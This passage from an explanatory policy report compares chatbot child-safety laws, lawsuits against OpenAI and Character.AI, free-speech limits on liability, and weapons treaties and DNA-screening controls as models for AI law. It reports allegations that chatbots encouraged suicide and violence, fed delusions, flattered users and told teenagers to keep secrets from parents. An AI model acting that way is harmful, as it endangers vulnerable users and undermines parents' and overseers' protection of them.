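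Adam's Law defines a companion more narrowly than New York's law does, covering chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It too lists many bad behaviours, including claims to be conscious, simulated romantic interest in a child, and "excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context". National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that operators must take reasonable measures intended to prevent this conduct. So a single gushing reply to a short story wouldn't by itself break the law, though a prosecutor and a company could still argue about what was reasonable.

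Some of California's rules are much easier to check. By default, a child can use a companion for no more than one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with notifications switched off. Only a parent can change these settings. The law also requires lasting memory to be off, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. It forbids operators to discourage a child from taking breaks, which fits the teasing goodbye better than anything on New York's list.

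Operators must check users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. They must also assess risks before launching a new companion and pay for independent audits, with the first generally due by January 2029. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over violations of some of the duties. Most of the law applies from July 1, 2027.

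The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said the bill was too prescriptive and opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a committee analysis in California State Assembly's *SB 1119*. In New York, business groups had complained of vagueness. Both objections can be fair, because detailed duties cost money to follow and general ones make it hard to tell whether a company has complied.

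California's SB 867 also bans one product outright. For four years, companies can't make or sell toys with chatbots in them for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Inspectors can enforce this ban without reading any conversations.

### Intent in Texas, dependence in China

Texas has a much shorter list. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. It protects adults as well as children. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

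The Texas provision's intent requirement protects a company from liability for one strange reply, but it also excuses most of what worries parents. If a chatbot has learned to encourage a depressed teenager's worst thoughts, the provision doesn't apply unless the attorney general can show that the company intended that result.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft was closer to New York's approach but covered users of every age. It would have banned providers from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent, and from obstructing anyone who wanted to leave. Providers would have had to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. The draft would also have banned "emotional traps" that lead people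 into unreasonable decisions. That phrase is no clearer than "flattery or sycophancy", and it gives officials a lot of discretion.

| Law | Trigger | Protected group | Proof required | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | A chatbot offers one of twelve listed features | Under-18s and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | The operator provided the feature; no proof of harm or intent | Attorney general |
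| California, SB 1119 | An operator fails to assess risks, apply default limits or take reasonable measures against listed conduct | Under-18s; SB 243's self-harm protocol covers everyone | The operator failed in a duty; private suits also need actual harm | Attorney general, certain other prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents |
| Texas, 2025 act | A system aims to incite self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | The company's intent | Attorney general |
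| China, December 2025 draft | A service manipulates users emotionally, encourages dependence or obstructs their exit | Everyone, with extra rules for children and older people | A breach of the provider's duties | Internet regulator and other authorities |

### Suing under consumer law

States can also act without a chatbot law. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

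The eight states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice while OpenAI told the public it was safe. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that Arizona also alleges the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so some allegations may concern an older product. The states haven't yet proved their allegations in court.

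A deception claim avoids the problem of defining manipulation. The state compares what the company told customers with what its product did, and courts have long made that comparison in cases about diet pills and used cars. Such a claim can also protect adults, whom the New York and California lists mostly leave out. But it depends on what the company promised, so a chatbot maker that made fewer safety claims would be harder to sue for the same conversation.

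The states have therefore added other grounds. They claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, and Nebraska also relies on its law about designing online services for children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Among other things, they want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that those models are aligned with human values, an order that seems hard to justify on the basis of misleading advertising.

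Before the lawsuits, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 to warn them about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, citing at least six deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a part, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

Families are suing too. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a suit in California's state courts over a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. It joined a dozen others there based on product liability and consumer fraud. These cases may change how chatbots behave sooner than the new statutes do, but each family has to show that the chatbot caused the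 death.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. It applies to court awards of damages as well as to statutes. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, a state would need a very strong justification for banning it because of its content, and would have to restrict no more speech than necessary. A law meant to protect children doesn't automatically meet that standard. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors.

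FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that AI output deserves protection like expression made with any other tool. It relies on a case in which two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms that an encyclopedia had wrongly identified as safe. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because fear of liability could stop people from sharing ideas. FIRE expects AI developers to respond to similar claims by withholding useful advice on anything from cleaning chemicals to leaking roofs.

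FIRE concedes that a chatbot is more than a reference book, since it can also be a companion or act on the user's behalf. The mushroom guide contained the same text for every reader, while a chatbot can hold a conversation with a user and tell them it loves them.

Garcia v. Character Technologies was the first case in which a court considered whether a companion chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, because she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

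The ruling offers Garcia's supporters little more than that. It was one trial judge's preliminary decision, which doesn't bind other courts, and Conway could have changed her mind after hearing the evidence. She never had to reconsider it because the parties settled in January 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over AI outputs that falsely accused him of crimes (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026). The decision was preliminary and used Delaware's lenient test, under which the alleged facts need only be conceivable. Still, a defamation claim treats the output as a statement about somebody. If such a claim succeeds, a company could be liable for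 what its chatbot produces even if the law regards that output as speech.

A social media case may matter more for the new chatbot laws. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a young user. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge distinguished liability for content from liability for design features and held that the First Amendment didn't bar the verdict. Meta expects to win on appeal.

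The distinction between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a video app, where autoplay works the same way whatever the video contains. New York's law calls its twelve categories "design features", but it identifies most of them by the words the chatbot produces. Its limit on memory and California's time limits look like rules about design. New York's ban on personal opinions looks much more like a rule about content, and is probably among the hardest parts of the law to defend. The state could more easily defend its ban on sexual material involving children, because the First Amendment doesn't protect such material when real children appear in it.

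Families of people shot at Florida State University in 2025 are suing OpenAI in Florida, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. One widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company. The plaintiffs then amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

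Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that business groups already call New York's law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. Vagueness is a separate argument from the one about speech, because a law can be invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. New York's legislators provided that if a court strikes down one part of the law, the rest survives, so a judge could reject the ban on flattery and leave the ban on encouraging suicide in force.

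## How do the laws on chemical and biological weapons separate peaceful from hostile work?

The laws on biological and chemical weapons separate peaceful from hostile work by its purpose, because a weapons programme mostly needs the same germs, chemicals and equipment as a hospital or a factory. Decades ago, the diplomats who outlawed these weapons had to choose between listing what was forbidden, as New York's legislators later did, and writing a general ban, as European legislators did. They chose a general ban, and for chemicals they later added lists of substances and a permanent staff of inspectors.

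Countries have copied the purpose test into their criminal law, where it works fairly well against people who mean harm. It works less well when a chatbot helps them, because software has no purpose that a court could punish and its developer usually doesn't know what a user is planning.

### A ban without a list of germs

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect in March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons, so countries could still make and store them.

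Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The text, which the non-profit NTI reproduces, counts preventing disease and protecting people as peaceful. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the ban is therefore not absolute. For example, a vaccine laboratory can keep dangerous bacteria, and an army can keep a little toxin to test its protective clothing.

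The Biological Weapons Convention uses the simplest form of the general purpose criterion, which judges an agent or toxin by its intended use. Type and quantity are evidence of that purpose, since a tonne of toxin is hard to explain as a supply for testing masks. But the treaty sets no numerical limits, so governments have to argue about each case.

Because the treaty has no list of germs, it also covers ones that nobody has made yet. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that American researchers used AI in August 2026 to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Article I applies to these viruses without amendment. They are lawful because their purpose is peaceful, but a virus designed the same way for a weapon would be illegal.

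Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't mention research, so people can disagree about when permitted research becomes forbidden development. It doesn't mention information either, although Article III forbids countries to help one another make or acquire these weapons.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits equipment "designed to use" germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Switzerland worried that hardly any equipment has only that use, and reserved the right to decide for itself which items the ban covered. The United States objected, and proposed judging items by whether their design showed a hostile use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet that test. A general-purpose AI model almost certainly wouldn't, because its developer designed it for a very wide range of tasks.

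### When chlorine becomes a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, defines the purpose test in more detail. Article II, available on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), counts a chemical as toxic if its action on living processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

On its own, that wording would cover much of the chemical industry. Chlorine qualifies, since the German army killed soldiers with it at Ypres in 1915. But factories also make it in enormous quantities, and waterworks use it to keep drinking water safe.

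An official applying Article II to a waterworks would next ask what the chlorine is for. Treating water is plainly one of the peaceful purposes the treaty permits, which include industrial, agricultural, research and medical uses. The treaty also permits protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that don't rely on poisoning people.

The official would then check whether the type and quantity of the chemical fit that purpose. A month's supply of chlorine would fit, but a hidden store that would last the town 50 years would not. Even if the owner claimed to be treating water, that store could count as a chemical weapon before anyone had released any of it.

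If a militia steals a cylinder of chlorine from a waterworks to attack a village, the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon because its purpose has changed. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria denied it. Chlorine isn't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, but that gave Syria no defence, because the lists don't determine what counts as a weapon.

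Under the same test, whether tear gas is legal depends on who uses it and why. Police may use it against a riot, but *Information About the Convention*, a guide by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), notes that armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

The weakness of the purpose test is that inspectors can't measure intent the way they can measure chlorine. A government that relied on this test alone might not learn that a stockpile was meant as a weapon until someone used it as one.

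### Lists that decide who gets inspected

The chemical treaty deals with this weakness by adding three lists, called schedules, that rank chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much legitimate industry needs them. Each schedule separates chemicals that could be used directly as weapons from the ingredients for making them.

| Group | Peaceful use | Main limits and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, including sarin and mustard gas | Very little | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
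| Schedule 2, including many ingredients for weapons | Some, usually in modest amounts | Countries declare plants that exceed a yearly threshold of between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3, including phosgene | Large-scale industry | Countries declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Chlorine, on no schedule | Large-scale industry | The ban on weapons applies, but chlorine production alone triggers no routine declaration |

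The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list the chemicals that determine which plants must report and admit inspectors. Nobody has to report a poison that isn't listed, but using it as a weapon is still illegal, so a government can't escape the ban by inventing a new chemical.

The treaty's definition of a weapons factory also excludes a plant that unavoidably makes a forbidden chemical as a by-product of ordinary production, provided the chemical is no more than 3% of the plant's output and the plant is open to inspection.

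Countries must make their first declarations within 30 days of joining. OPCW inspectors then visit plants to check those declarations. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere on the other's territory. The accused country can't refuse, though it can protect unrelated secrets. No member made such a request in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these inspections would work against a government determined to hide something.

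By July 2023, every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that had declared a stockpile of chemical weapons had destroyed it, with inspectors watching. But Syria's conduct showed that a member could declare a stockpile and still use a common industrial chemical as a weapon.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. Lentzos (2025) points out in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, written for a UN committee, that the convention still has no formal system for checking compliance half a century after taking effect. Members are supposed to exchange reports about their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many don't, and nobody has the power to check the reports. Fluegel (2025) compares the arrangement to a gentleman's agreement in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

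The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this only in 1992. The treaty still seems to have done some good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the negotiations, argues that it helped keep biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared.

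Compliance is harder to verify for biological weapons than for chemical ones, partly because quantity is a poorer clue. A chemical arsenal needs tonnes of ingredients, but a small sample of a living organism can grow into a large one, so an inspector who finds only a few vials learns little. Fluegel adds that laboratories use the same equipment and processes to make medicines as to make weapons, which is why some specialists think true verification may be impossible.

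Lewis recalls that officials once considered restricting breweries because their equipment could produce biological weapons. He also says the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan partly because of soil samples and satellite images. Lewis calls the factory a suspected biological weapons site, but American officials alleged in 1998 that it was linked to nerve gas. Either way, the bombing shows how badly governments can err when they guess a factory's purpose from outside.

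### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

During the 1990s, negotiators worked on a protocol to the biological treaty that would have added declarations, laboratory visits, investigations and an organisation to run them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and that visits could expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and biodefence laboratories.

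The opponents' first argument had some force, since a visitor can't read a scientist's intentions. But supporters didn't need visits to catch every cheat, because a country that had to explain its large laboratories to foreigners would have found it harder to hide a programme as large as the Soviet one. The talks stopped because decisions required every country's agreement.

Members returned to the question in 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, including verification. In December 2025 the group again failed to finish its report. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to consider the results, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary on The Trench by a long-time observer of the talks.

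By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or in private discussions. But the agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and any one country can still block the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised objections, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over when countries may refuse to export biological materials and technology.

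The group scheduled its last session for December 7 to 11, 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who led the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse without a deal. The draft deal would create another group to discuss verification rather than send out inspectors. CBW Events reports that in August delegates were still arguing about whether any arrangements the new group considered could be legally binding, and that the United States was among those raising questions.

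Less than a year earlier, President Trump had unexpectedly taken up the subject, telling the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025, that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel urged other countries to use the political opening, even though AI couldn't close the gap in the treaty by itself.

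The Trench was less hopeful. Trump had spent under two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and his government submitted no working paper to the December talks. At an American side event in Geneva that month, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested AI could help countries complete their reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but didn't mention it when he returned to verification at the end of his remarks.

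Some of DiNanno's suggestions sound useful. Software could scan thousands of scientific papers and flag a supposed vaccine institute that never publishes anything about vaccines. But that would only be a reason to ask questions, and somebody would still need the authority to visit the institute. A government accused on the basis of the software's output would also want to know who trained it and on what data. Russia and China would be unlikely to trust a system trained by the United States, and Washington would presumably be just as suspicious of a Chinese one.

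Lewis doubts that governments will agree on a new treaty about AI and biological weapons, because they lack a shared view of the danger and each additional participant makes a deal harder to reach. He would start with what the existing agreements need. The biological treaty's longest-standing need is a way to check whether members obey it.

### The purpose test in American criminal law

Both treaties bind governments, and Garcia (2004) explains in *Biological and Chemical Weapons* that members must restrict what people do within their territory. The United States did this for biological weapons through the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (U.S. Congress), which also states that Congress didn't intend to restrain peaceful research.

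The main offence is in section 175 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so, can go to prison for life. The definition of that phrase in Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* closely follows the treaty by covering any purpose other than preventing disease, protection, genuine research or other peaceful work.

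A separate offence in section 175 covers people who knowingly possess a biological agent or toxin of a type or quantity that peaceful purposes don't reasonably justify. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone planned an attack. A man with a freezer full of deadly toxin and no research project could be charged even if he had never threatened anybody.

Section 229 prohibits making, possessing or using chemical weapons, and knowingly helping anyone to do so. It copies the chemical treaty's definition of these weapons, which, taken literally, covers almost any poisoning. Prosecutors used the section to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover. The victim burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided that Congress hadn't meant to turn an ordinary local assault into a chemical weapons crime.

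Bond's case shows a risk of broadly banning harmful uses of AI. A definition that diplomats wrote to stop armies from evading a weapons ban may produce absurd results when a prosecutor applies it to a jealous spouse's crime, and judges then have to add limits that the text doesn't contain.

Section 842(p) is the most relevant to helpful chatbots because it covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information on how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The maximum sentence is 20 years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), prosecutors must prove either that the person intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or that they knew the recipient intended to use it for one.

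Under section 842(p), a chemistry teacher who explains explosions to a class commits no crime, even if a pupil later builds a bomb, unless the pupil had told her about his plan and she carried on with the lesson.

### Who is guilty when the chatbot helps?

If a man tells a chatbot that he wants to infect a crowd and gets a plan from it, he has shown a hostile purpose but may not yet have committed any of these crimes. Section 842(p) applies to people who give instruction, and he only received it. He can't be guilty of conspiracy either, since that requires an agreement with another person.

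Prosecutors could charge someone with attempting to make a biological weapon once he took a substantial step towards it, such as ordering materials. They might argue that a long and detailed planning conversation was a substantial step, but a court could easily disagree. If he passed the plan to a friend who he knew wanted to carry it out, section 842(p) would apply.

The developer would be harder to prosecute. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do and know, and "distribute by any means" is broad enough that a prosecutor could apply it to a chatbot's answers. But section 842(p) requires knowledge about the person who receives the information, and if the conversation was automatic, no employee knew about the man or his plan. The company knew only that some of its millions of users might be dangerous.

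In a 2023 civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court took a similar view of general knowledge. The family of a man killed by the Islamic State in Istanbul had sued social media companies for aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services, but the Court unanimously held that this didn't amount to aiding the attack.

But prosecutors could argue that the company knew what this user intended if its monitoring software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company left the account open while the chatbot continued to help. They could make a similar argument if managers strongly suspected what was happening and deliberately avoided finding out, because courts treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. A company that never set up monitoring would be safer from prosecution than a careful one that read the warning and responded badly.

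Developers of open-weight models are even less likely to be liable under these laws, because they never see users' conversations and rarely learn who the users are. They would probably be guilty only if they released a model intending to help attackers.

Other offences might fill some of the gaps. Doyle (2003) notes in *Bomb-Making Online* that giving instructions can amount to aiding and abetting, conspiracy or soliciting a crime. But each of these also requires a guilty state of mind. Software could therefore give dangerous help without anyone committing an offence, because the user may not have done enough, the developer may not have known enough, and the software isn't a person who can be charged.

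The scientists in Anthropic's misuse report illustrate a different limit of these laws. The company couldn't show that any of them intended harm, and section 175 permits "bona fide research". Even if one of them were working on a weapon, Anthropic would have broken the law against assisting a foreign state only if it had helped knowingly.

### When instructions are speech

The requirement of intent or knowledge also helps these laws survive First Amendment challenges. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, governments can punish people for advocating crime only if they are trying to provoke immediate lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. A person who writes that the world would be better without banks can't be punished for it, even if a reader later robs one.

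A federal appeals court treated detailed instructions differently in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993, a man who had bought the manual followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

For the purposes of the early legal argument, Paladin conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and knew they would, but claimed that the First Amendment still protected it. The court disagreed and let the case go to trial, reasoning that a publisher who deliberately helps murderers can't escape liability just because the help comes in print. Paladin settled in 1999 before a jury heard the evidence.

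Paladin's concession makes the case much less useful against other publishers. The judges warned that the First Amendment might protect someone who merely foresees, or even knows, that information could be misused. Otherwise, a publisher of chemistry textbooks could be liable if a reader built a bomb. The ruling binds only the federal courts in five states, from Maryland to South Carolina.

Congress was struggling with the same problem at the time. The bill that became section 842(p) took three Congresses to pass, partly because of free-speech concerns, as Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* recounts. A U.S. Department of Justice (1997) report for legislators helped the bill's supporters. It found that terrorist "cookbooks" were already easy to get, online and elsewhere, which made the danger look real but also suggested that punishing one more publisher wouldn't remove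 the information.

AI developers could easily distinguish themselves from Paladin, which had admitted wanting criminal customers, because they forbid dangerous uses and train their models to refuse them. A developer that advertised a model to would-be poisoners would be in the same position as Paladin.

The developer's case is weaker when a chatbot writes a plan for one man who has just said whom he wants to kill, because that is closer to private teaching than to publishing. The First Amendment would almost certainly not protect a human tutor who did the same. But even if courts decide that a chatbot's output isn't speech, section 842(p) would still require a guilty person.

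### What an AI law could borrow

The chemical treaty's most useful idea for AI is to define the ban separately from the list. New York's chatbot law bans only the manipulative tactics it lists, so a tactic that legislators forgot is legal until the attorney general adds it. A law on biological weapons could instead prohibit anyone from knowingly helping to make one by any means, and separately list the subjects on which developers must test their models and keep records. If a subject were left off the list, developers might not test for it, but knowingly helping to make a weapon would still be illegal.

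The treaty's use of quantity would be harder to copy in AI rules. Thirty tonnes of a chemical is a sensible threshold because a few grams can't supply an army. This approach already works less well for biology, and it fails for information because one copy of a good plan is as useful as a thousand. Some AI bills instead use the computing power used to train a model. That measures the scale of training and indicates little about what the model produces, but it does spare small companies from duties designed for large ones.

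The treaty's declaration rules also avoid the need to prove intent. The owner of a chemical plant above the threshold must report its production and admit inspectors even if everyone agrees that he only wants to make plastics. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to test whether their models give dangerous help and to act on warnings about particular users. It could then fine a company that didn't, without proving that anyone there wanted a weapon. Careful developers would pay for checks that mostly find nothing, as chemical companies do. Some dangerous help would still come from models too small or too widely copied for the rules to cover, just as chlorine comes from plants that don't have to declare it.

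## What do controls on materials, laboratories and gene synthesis achieve?

Controls on materials can stop a dangerous project no matter which chatbot, if any, the person used. Anyone with a plan for a biological weapon still has to obtain a germ, a toxin or the DNA to make one. Governments therefore list dangerous items, license the laboratories and exporters that handle them, vet the people involved and, increasingly, expect suppliers to check each order.

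These controls work best when a buyer has to go through a law-abiding supplier. They offer less protection against trusted insiders, unlisted materials and sellers outside the rules. In November 2026 the United States adopted strict checks on made-to-order DNA, but the checks apply only to buyers who receive federal research funding.

### Licensing the laboratory

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post. Owning the bacteria wasn't a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misleading the supplier about his laboratory. The next year, Congress responded by ordering controls on transfers of dangerous germs. Congress extended the controls to possession after someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001. Those letters infected 22 people and killed five, and cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to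 Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

The US health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers roughly 60 germs and toxins. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. The Congressional Research Service finds no other overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security that has enforceable penalties.

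Background checks don't stop everyone. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist authorised to work with anthrax at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. The government has since required closer monitoring of people who handle the most dangerous items on the list, because someone who passes a check can become dangerous later.

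Licensed laboratories also make mistakes. The US Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria to other laboratories for years, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Officials have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident. In Reedley, California, a city inspector discovered one in 2022 after noticing a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty building.

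The list can't include germs that nobody knows about yet. Nobody could have listed the virus that causes Covid-19 before it appeared. A germ that someone designs with AI could be missing for the same reason, even if it were more dangerous than anything on the list.

### Exports, bomb ingredients and chemical plants

Iraq made chemical weapons in the 1980s partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought together governments that wanted to stop such sales. They formed the Australia Group, which now includes 42 countries and the EU and keeps common lists of chemicals, germs, toxins and equipment. The group has no treaty and can't punish anyone. Each government decides under its own law whether to license an export.

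Two of the group's practices make the lists harder to evade. If one member has refused a sale, the others are supposed to consult that member before approving the same sale. Members also require a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows, or officials warn, that the buyer may want them for a weapon. The group therefore combines a list with a purpose test, much as the chemical weapons treaty does.

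The Australia Group's controls cover some software and technical know-how, but exempt public information and basic scientific research. The exemption for public information would probably apply to an open-weight model once its developer had published it. China and Russia aren't members, and several developing countries have long complained that the group keeps useful technology from them.

Export licences suit specialised goods with few buyers, but the EU's regulation on explosives precursors, in force since February 2021, covers chemicals that hairdressers, gardeners and pool owners buy regularly. Shops can't sell the riskiest ones to the public above certain concentrations unless the country runs a licensing scheme and the customer has a licence. Businesses can still buy them, but the seller must check who the customer is, what trade they're in and what they want the chemical for. Anyone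 can buy a wider group of products, but shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

A report helps only if somebody acts on it. Before Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, he registered a farm business, which gave him an innocent-looking reason to buy fertiliser for his bomb. Customs officers had passed his name to the security service because of a small chemical order from Poland, but the service didn't follow it up in time. The case predates the current EU rules, and Norway isn't in the EU. But a law requiring AI companies to report worrying users could fail in the same way if it sent thousands of reports to an office with six employees.

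The American programme for chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007 and had a different problem in that it could expire. Plants had to report holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The government judged some 3,200 sites to be high-risk. These sites had to meet security goals, such as controlling who came in, but could choose how. Officials also checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watchlist.

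The programme's authority lapsed on July 28, 2023. The House had just voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Officials could no longer require plants to keep their fences and guards, and the watchlist checks stopped. Congress still hadn't restored the programme two years later. An expiry date is attractive in an AI law because the technology changes quickly, but it can end a rule that almost every legislator supports.

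### How a company checks a DNA order

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence as a text file to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to her. In 2002 scientists showed they could build poliovirus this way, without a sample of the virus. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private companies then began to work out how to prevent misuse, and by the mid-2000s they had software for checking orders.

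In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, describes how DNA orders are screened. Software compares each order with databases of known germs and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, their institution and their plans before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory at a well-known university would probably get its order after a few questions, but the company should refuse the same order from someone with no institution and no explanation.

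Most matches are innocent, because scientists study dangerous germs to treat the diseases they cause, and harmless organisms share many of the same genes. Suppose a company receives one dangerous order and 100,000 harmless ones, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one, and the software might not flag it at all. A stricter setting would miss fewer dangerous orders but flag more harmless ones.

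Companies and officials have disagreed about how much of the screening to leave to human judgement. Federal guidance in 2010 recommended looking only at the closest match in the database. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, instead had an employee look through all the matches, which was more likely to catch something odd but harder than applying a clear rule. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the guidance acknowledged scientists' criticism of its method but said it would be hard to write clear, consistent criteria for when a person should review a match.

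### The honour system and the 2024 framework

The consortium's members agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. Gammack calls it useful but "largely an honor system", because the companies only ask one another to comply. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning down a sale, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost modest but agrees that companies that screen are at a disadvantage, and adds that some American suppliers and many foreign ones don't screen.

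The Biden administration tried to change the incentive by attaching conditions to federal research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024, under the president's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal life sciences money would have to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A supplier could choose its own screening software, according to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), and largely attested to its own compliance.

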